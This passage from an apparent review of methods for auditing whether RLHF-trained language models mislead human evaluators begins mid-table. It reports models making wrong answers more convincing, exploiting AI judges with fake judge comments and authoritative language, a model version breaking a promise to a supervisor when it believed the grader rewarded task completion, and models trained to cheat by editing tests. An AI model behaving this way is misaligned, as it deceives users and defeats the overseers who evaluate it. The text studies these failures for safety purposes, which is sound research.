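| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time. If correctness stayed near one half, the formulas above give a rise in f of about 22 points, close to the measured 24, and a fall in t of about 10. So the trained model's arguments made readers more likely to accept wrong answers and apparently less likely to accept right ones.

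For the false positive rate, the researchers drew 200 questions, balanced between those both versions got right and those both got wrong. That suggests about 100 questions per setting. If so, the 95% interval around each increase is roughly 13 points either way, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance, but their size is uncertain. A comparison by reader supports the result. Evaluation error rose for 71% and 76% of the question-answering readers and for nine of the ten programmers, with p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

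The readers didn't try less hard with the trained model's outputs, either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained version's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The readers' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Both the trained and untrained models invented quotations, but the untrained model's quotations were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so readers relied on tests instead of following the code. Some of these programs passed all three to five tests that a reader wrote, while the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first.

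Part of the programming result may be real improvement that an all-or-nothing gold label doesn't measure, since a program that handles ordinary inputs is better than one that handles none. The paper's examples are mixed. In two, the trained model's incorrect program passed more of the full APPS tests than the untrained model's (26.8% against 0%, and 44.7% against 34.2%), and in two it passed fewer (26.8% against 58.3%, and 32.6% against 58.1%). Reporting the average share of tests passed alongside strict correctness would help show whether the programs improved.

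The most useful control replaced the flawed reward with the gold labels. Training on these labels raised correctness, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it did with the flawed reward. This comparison used 160 of the 250 questions. It suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, were the main cause of the more convincing mistakes. An auditor who has the resources for a second training run should consider the same control.

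Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem without readers, using a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

### The dispute over the training setup

These results support a strong conclusion only if the training resembled ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that the training for question answering did not. They reran that training with the general reward model and, as in the original, the predicted score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published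 starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

They traced this to missing information. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. They could therefore reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether it was true, and a model trained under these conditions can learn only to sound right.

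Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and told the reward model which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

Because several things had changed at once, the researchers ran an ablation, repeating the test with one change undone to isolate its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. However, accuracy no longer fell as the predicted score rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts had removed that decline, but the researchers did not test the two separately. The original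 decline was only about two points, so it matters less than the failure to improve.

The programming setup had milder problems. It cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that readers found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a small academic budget.

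Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how often readers would accept those answers. Its mistakes could be more convincing even though it is much more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF with paid annotators, and think its setup probably inflated the effects considerably.

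The original team replied that it had used flawed reward models intentionally, to imitate flawed supervision. A person with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and earlier studies had also withheld the text from judges. The team still considers the behavior unintended because it had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. It also argued that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits.

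The reply's strongest point is about intent, since a reward that can be exploited isn't an instruction to exploit it. Its argument about hurried people is also reasonable up to a point. But a hurried person can still look up a quotation, as the readers in the study could, and the reward model could not. In the earlier debate study, judges who could not see the text had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but according to the critique the paper never mentions the shortened stories or presents the missing information as part of the design.

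The question-answering result supports a narrower claim than the original one. Human readers who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model, and a fault in the training code changes the explanation for that measurement but not the measurement itself. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has the information needed to tell right from wrong, and it is weak evidence about RLHF in which both have it. The programming result holds up better, although it comes from ten readers and a reward that the researchers designed to be shallow.

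The dispute suggests checking the training inputs in future audits before blaming the readers' scores. An auditor can sample training prompts exactly as the model and the reward model received them and ask someone to answer the questions from those alone. Counting how often the model gave each letter would also have helped. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more generally that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence if safety decisions are to rest on them.

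### Planting errors

Gold labels can be the most expensive part of an audit. A cheaper option is to start with correct outputs, insert known mistakes and count how many the readers catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. Then they saw the system's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each, again from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some of the system's scores by at least two points. They told the participants that the system could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

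After the researchers discarded doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of them, including 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They also raised false alarms on 10% of the scores that were approximately right. The false alarm rate matters because a reader who rejects everything catches every error. If a rating of 3 or more counts as acceptance, the experts accepted 90% of the approximately right scores and 56% of the planted errors, a gap of 34 percentage points.

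Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts noticed 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The paper emphasizes instead that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time, with ties counting as half. Both figures are accurate, but the 44% is more relevant to a developer who acts only on outright objections.

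The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They could revise their own ratings after seeing the system's, and they revised 21% of ratings on planted errors and 17% on correct scores. An auditor who looked only at the revised ratings would have missed much of what the experts had noticed.

An auditor can also test for persuasion by planting the same mistake in outputs from both versions of a model. For example, the old and new chatbots might both correctly tell the tenant that her notice period is 60 days. The auditor changes this to 30 in both answers and gives each answer to different readers who have the contract. If readers catch the mistake in 60% of the old version's answers but only 40% of the new version's, the new way of writing makes errors harder to see. Because the mistake is identical, the comparison doesn't depend on which questions each version gets wrong.

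However, a planted error may be easier to catch than one the model makes itself. Training on readers' approval favors mistakes that get past readers, and planted mistakes have not been selected in this way. Dong and colleagues also excluded errors that experts could not have identified from the video alone. One of the videos already contained a mistake of that kind, placing DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their first round, while the AI system flagged it. The catch rate therefore applies to errors that readers are equipped to find. The study is also small, and a single researcher who had seen the system's comments set the correct scores. However, the 77% figure barely changed when the researchers used only the experts' blind ratings.

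The choice of errors matters too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The reviewers were AI systems, so the results are weak evidence about human readers, but a test with only inserted mistakes would have missed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An auditor should include omissions, particularly of conditions and exceptions, and choose the other errors from mistakes the model has made.

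### Giving the model conflicting beliefs

Reader studies show how outputs affect people, but not whether the model is responding to its users' wishes or to whatever earns a high score, because both usually lead to the same output. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by making a model believe that what users want conflicts with what scores well. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

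They start with a choice that has no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages which state that the automated grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Then both copies write ordinary programs, and the measure is

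gap = (share using comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (share using them when users want them and the grader wants loops)

The gap is about zero for a model that follows neither preference, positive for one that follows the grader's, and negative for one that follows the users'. The documents describe only what each side prefers, not how AI models respond, to keep the model from merely imitating examples.

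The conflict is necessary because a model's response to a single belief is ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be chasing a score, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In early experiments that used one belief at a time, models trained to please different parties responded similarly, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Stating the preferences in the prompt also works poorly, because models can recognize the test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

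Højmark and colleagues applied the method to the versions of o3 mentioned earlier. The gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, while the results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. They then tested conflicts over honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences.

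*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one. A standard honesty test would give a misleading impression of the late version, which might behave well only because it expected honesty to score well.

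To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully worked, but the method can err towards the grader. They also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Cheating raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, which Redwood had independently judged the weaker cheater.

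The study used automated graders, mostly for code, so the results don't show that models track the tastes of human readers. In principle, the documents could describe raters who prefer agreement and users who want their mistakes corrected. The researchers say the method could extend to other tendencies but have not tried this one. The method requires retraining the model, so outside auditors usually can't use it on a commercial system. The researchers had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model may mean only that the model failed to absorb or apply the beliefs.

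Even if the true gap were zero, there could still be persuasive errors, because a convincing style can spread without any beliefs about the grader. Only a test with readers would reveal those errors.

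## Training outputs to be checkable

After training, an audit can show how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer can also work toward this during training by rewarding the model for solutions that are easy to check. Having people check every solution would be slow, and the model could learn to exploit their mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a much weaker language model as the checker during training, and people tested the result only after training.

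### Correct answers with unreadable reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model only to be correct. It wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a program rewarded each solution whose final answer matched the known one. This reward is a gold label, so the model could gain nothing by persuading anyone. Its accuracy rose substantially, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even though they still reached the right answer. The reward did not discourage this because it depended only on the final answer.

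The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They did worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. A perfect gold label therefore removes the reward for persuasion but doesn't keep a model's work readable.

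### Completeness and soundness

The proposed remedy comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks claims made by a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Here the prover is the model that writes solutions. The verifier is a smaller model that reads a problem x and a solution z and returns a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

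- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** if any prover of the same kind, including one trained to deceive, writes a wrong solution, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

If the verifier takes the reader's place in the approval identity, completeness means p and t both equal 1, and soundness means f equals 0. Soundness is stricter than a low false positive rate in an audit because it covers the most deceptive solutions such a prover could write, not just the mistakes one model makes. No neural network meets either condition exactly, so the researchers looked for a prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that is hard to fool with a limited amount of training.

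To get there, they ask the same prover to play two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in the sneaky role wrong ones. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, q) should satisfy

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

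These conditions lead to soundness if the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds to maximize its reward. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by writing that solution, which would increase the verifier's loss. The outcome is therefore stable only when no wrong solution scores above 0. Kirchner and colleagues prove that such a stable outcome exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. However, the proof allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, and a language model can't represent every such function. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find the stable outcome.

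### One round with made-up scores

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the prover's initial training took about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The researchers trained each model on a different half of the problems.

Each round starts by training the verifier on correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, labeled by their final answers. The verifier learns to score the correct ones higher under the Bradley–Terry rule, and its scores can now be any number, not only values from 0 to 1. Then the prover writes a batch of solutions in each role. In the sneaky role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

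The reward rule that worked best subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. If the difference is positive, a solution that fits the role earns that amount, and one that doesn't fit loses it. Every solution at or below the average gets −1.

Suppose the problem is: "A tenant paid a deposit of $1,200. The landlord keeps a quarter of it for damage and another $60 for cleaning. How much does the tenant get back?" The answer is $840. In this example the average score in each role is 1.

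| Role | Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $840, clear steps | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Helpful | $840, muddled steps | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Helpful | $900, forgets the cleaning but reads well | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Helpful | $300, makes no sense | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Sneaky | $855, subtracts the $60 before taking a quarter | 2.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
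| Sneaky | $1,260, adds the cleaning fee | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Sneaky | $840, clear steps | 3.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Sneaky | $900, rambling | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Training makes the clear $840 solution more likely in the helpful role and the $855 solution more likely in the sneaky one. The next verifier then trains on solutions like the $855 one, labeled as wrong. If it scores them −0.5, they fall below the average and receive −1, so the sneaky prover has to produce a different flaw. Both models restart from their original state in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

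This rule breaks the first of the two reward conditions. The correct but muddled solution gets −1, while a wrong solution just above the average would lose less. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule designed to obey both conditions, which gave a solution the verifier's score if it fit the role and −2 if it didn't, but it worked worse. They suspect that solutions for the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognize the style instead of the mistake. Under this rule, a small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions throughout training. Under the rule that worked better, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Anyone who trains a checker on deliberate errors should therefore make sure that the wrong solutions are written in the same style as the helpful ones.

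### What people could check afterward

In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training and did not learn whether their judgments were right. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance. They also left out problems that a prover always or never solved, about a third in each round. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a reader's accuracy is (1 + t − f)/2. It depends only on the gap between t and f, so a change in accuracy doesn't show which of the two changed.

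Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. The prover also became much more accurate, but its gain was only about half that of the model trained purely to be right. This shortfall is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points.

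A program assigned each solution's gold label based on its final answer, but readers had to judge whether the whole solution was valid. A reader who rejected a correct answer because the reasoning made no sense would have been marked wrong, which may explain some of the extra errors on the unintelligible solutions.

The method worked only with verifiers in a certain range of sizes. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Different training settings might have fixed these problems, but a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and a sneaky prover may more easily predict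 the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself.

The evidence on how well people judge sneaky solutions is much weaker, coming from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but they judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue alone could have caused the decline, while learning would have hidden part of it. GPT-4's assessments do suggest that the flaws became subtler, since its average score across the parts of each sneaky solution rose while its score for the worst part stayed very low.

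The main test shows that people could check the helpful prover's honest mistakes, but soundness is about deliberate ones. The only human evidence on deliberate mistakes suggests that they become harder to catch.

### Rewarding conviction alone

The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. This resembles ordinary RLHF in which the developer retrains the reward model between rounds. They called it iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then added samples of its solutions to the verifier's training data.

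The verifier generally became harder to exploit, and some mid-sized verifiers eventually withstood the full length of training. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but that result comes from the same flawed pilot and can't rule out an improvement. Still, a verifier that one model can't exploit doesn't necessarily mean that the model's work has become easier for people to check.

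### What the method depends on

The method needs gold labels to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to determine whether the prover has fitted its role. It thus makes correct work readable when the developer can already recognize correct work, but no program can look up the answer to the tenant's question about her contract. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this. They trained on a single collection of fairly easy problems with standardized solutions.

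They were also surprised that what helped a small verifier helped people. Both probably benefit when a solution states every step, but a computer can check things that people can't read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 is an extreme case. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it consists of millions of lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct, but mathematicians were struggling to understand it.

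Newer studies give mixed evidence about whether outputs that are more useful to another model also tend to be more useful to people. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that people tended to rank a model's reasoning higher when it led other models to the same answer more consistently.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on several kinds of written reasoning and asked 100 people to rate the same kinds. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but people found it the hardest to follow. Their median rating for how well they could follow each step was 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.54 for summaries of that reasoning. They also thought the summaries had fewer gaps (4.54 against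 3.33), although the researchers had asked for summaries of under 100 words, which must leave out much of a long argument. Neither rankings nor ratings show which version would have helped people catch a mistake.

Models trained without a prover-verifier game also show a tension between accuracy and legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings of a larger model's reasoning, recorded whether the small models could finish the problem from each one, and averaged the results. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, accuracy and usefulness to the small models had a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, at 81%, ranked eleventh for usefulness, though one of the next most accurate ranked first.

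A developer could use a similar test as a reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes training that gives a model extra reward when the first 30–90% of its reasoning lets another model reach the right answer. Both methods measure or reward something like completeness, since they test whether good reasoning helps a weaker model succeed. Neither includes a sneaky prover, so neither tests whether the weaker model would notice bad reasoning. Both used models rather than people as checkers.

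### Separating the solver from the explainer

In the original game, the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this made the legibility tax look larger than it needs to be. They proposed training one model to solve problems however works best and a second to turn its reasoning into a readable justification. They also worried that pressure on a model's private reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

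Kim and Lee tested this idea by training a solver for accuracy, freezing it, and training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions. The translator earns a reward for convincing the verifier only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while the prover in their version of the ordinary game got only 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of its poor accuracy.

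They did not test people. They report, only from looking at examples, that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. Their verifier also had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, making the two much closer in size than OpenAI's verifier and prover.

Separating the roles creates a further problem when the solver is wrong, as it was in 43% of cases here. The translator then receives a penalty of 2 if it doesn't keep the wrong answer or if its solution scores below the batch average. If its solution scores above the average, the penalty grows with the score but, with batches of four, never exceeds about 1.7. The translator therefore minimizes its penalty by defending the wrong answer slightly more convincingly than average, and has no incentive to reveal the mistake. In theory a sound verifier would reject such a defense, but a human reader might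 not.

Some models may already have a similar separation. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three of the 14 models it tested often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words while reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with one of these models on another company's servers and found an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

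### Training with an opponent

Debate training is meant to work without gold labels. One model proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge picks the winner. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training models to win such debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single model to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

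In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested the method at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge gives the reward. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The judge was smaller than the model being trained and stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the known answers to the problems only to measure the results.

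A single model wrote a solution as "Alice" and a critique as "Bob". The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes were for Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25.

Without Bob, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted fake judge comments. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

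With Bob, the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers about as well as before for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is small, and the researchers overstate its certainty by treating several answers to the same question as independent. The stability is more useful, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

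Simpler changes to the judge's task did not help. The model exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. When solutions were requested in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. In another experiment, training on a fifth of the problems hurt the model's mathematics on new problems far more than its ability to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model can learn to persuade the judge from relatively few examples and apply this to any question.

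Debate also gives Bob a reason to exploit the judge. In early experiments his critiques became very long and he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. Even then he used bold type and emphatic language, and with a weakened judge he invented quotations. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded when Alice lost, and late in training he rarely confirmed them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may argue unfairly, because the developer keeps only Alice's first solution. They acknowledge that a word limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

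*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which involved no training, found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge also checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A hurried human judge might well not check them.

Kenton and colleagues did not test people either. Alice was instructed to give reasoning that a less capable judge could follow, but during training the judge also had Bob's critique, and a user would see only Alice's solution. Nobody has yet measured whether debate training makes Alice's solutions easier for a person to check without the critique. One way to find out would be to run the 45-second test on solutions from before and after debate training.

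## Changing what the reader knows before scoring

In a debate, a critic tells the judge what an answer left out. A developer can also change what a reader knows before she scores an answer, using only one answer and one reader. The reader can work out her own answer before reading the model's, or wait to see how the model's advice turned out. The developer can also show her more of what the model did, or account for what she couldn't see.

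### Answering before reading

In commit-first judging, the judge records an answer to the question before using the model's output. The output passes only if its answer matches the judge's. A rater checking the tenant's chatbot would read the contract, write down whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and then open the reply. The reply's confident tone can't affect the answer she has already written down.

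*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with language models judging grade-school math. The model in training learned from its own verdicts on its answers. It had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not improve. A judge told to recompute each answer with the model's answer in view still had a false positive rate of 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write its own answer before comparing the two.

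The model's answer was still visible in that version, so the difference came from the order of the steps. Both figures come from only 128 questions, so a rate of 0.012 is roughly one accepted mistake. But hiding the model's answer completely gave nearly the same rate on all 1,319 test questions.

A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong output only by making the same mistake. If a is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the model gets wrong, the false positive rate has a ceiling:

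f ≤ 1 − a

Zhou's judge was much better at the task than the model and solved 93% of the problems, so its ceiling was about 0.07. A rate of 0.719 is far above that, which means the judge's supposedly independent calculation depended on the answer it was checking. When Zhou trained the model with rewards based on verdicts from a judge that never saw the model's answers, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

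Committing to an answer first also makes the reader reject some correct outputs. Suppose a question has two possible answers, as the tenant's does, and the reader's own answer is right with probability a whatever the model says. She approves correct outputs at the rate t = a and wrong ones at the rate f = 1 − a, so the gap t − f is 2a − 1. With a = 0.9 the gap is 0.8, and with a = 0.6 it is 0.2. A reader who can only guess approves half of all outputs, right or wrong, so her score contains no information about correctness, even though no output can persuade her. If there are many possible answers, a reader who can't solve the problem rejects nearly everything.

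Zhou saw the same dependence in a programming test that used the judge's verdicts to pick the best of 16 programs. Committing first narrowed the gap between approval and correctness from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap widened from 59 to 64 points. The math version also needs a short final answer to compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

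### Copying the judge's mistakes

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined what happens when selection continues against a judge that is wrong. A search wrote 96 programs per run in 12 rounds, using the two best programs from each round as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from tests the search could see and half from an AI judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests, in two runs of each kind:

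| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge quoted the faulty line of a program as a reason for giving it a perfect score. On the duration task, the judge's own program accepted input that it should have rejected. Programs could no longer get a high score by persuading the judge, but they could by reproducing its mistake. In one commit-first run, the surviving programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's program, 0.667, while the score guiding the search was 0.99.

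Gozel suggests checking in advance by asking the judge to solve the task several times and marking its answers with hidden tests. The check cost pennies, and neither of the two judges solved the duration task in three attempts. The check is less reassuring about the success on intervals, because the stronger judge solved that task only once in three attempts and might have committed to a wrong answer on another run. The smaller, cheaper judge solved it every time.

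The experiment covers four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also surveyed eight widely used evaluation toolkits. None of the 24 relevant default configurations used commit-first judging. Nine had the judge reason step by step with the output in view, the approach that left Zhou's judge at 0.719.

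### When people commit first

Most of the evidence about people comes from studies of AI advice, which measure the person's own decision rather than a score for the AI. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a human-first workflow, in which people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. It notes that people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident.

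In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's predictions from the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who committed first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis afterward. Committing first took no extra time, but the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and those who saw its predictions from the start did marginally better. If raters behaved the same way, t and f would both fall, which reduces persuasion but doesn't necessarily make the scores more informative.

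*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found, in an experiment with 199 people, that three designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric judgments of violence risk in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Asking for a first guess may not offer much protection when people have little idea of the answer. Motivation may matter too, since the designs failed most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

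None of these studies trained a model on people's committed answers. A developer who tries it can have raters record one answer before reading the output and another afterward, without requiring the two to match. Suppose that, in 100 judgments with gold labels, raters switch from right to wrong 10 times and from wrong to right 25 times. The outputs corrected more mistakes than they caused, but a rule requiring the answers to match would have rejected the 25 outputs that corrected a rater.

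### Ratings given too early

Readers sometimes can't tell whether an answer is true when they get it, but find out later. A customer who asks a chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution learns the answer after she buys it. If the developer asks for her rating at the end of the chat, she won't yet know whether a yes was true.

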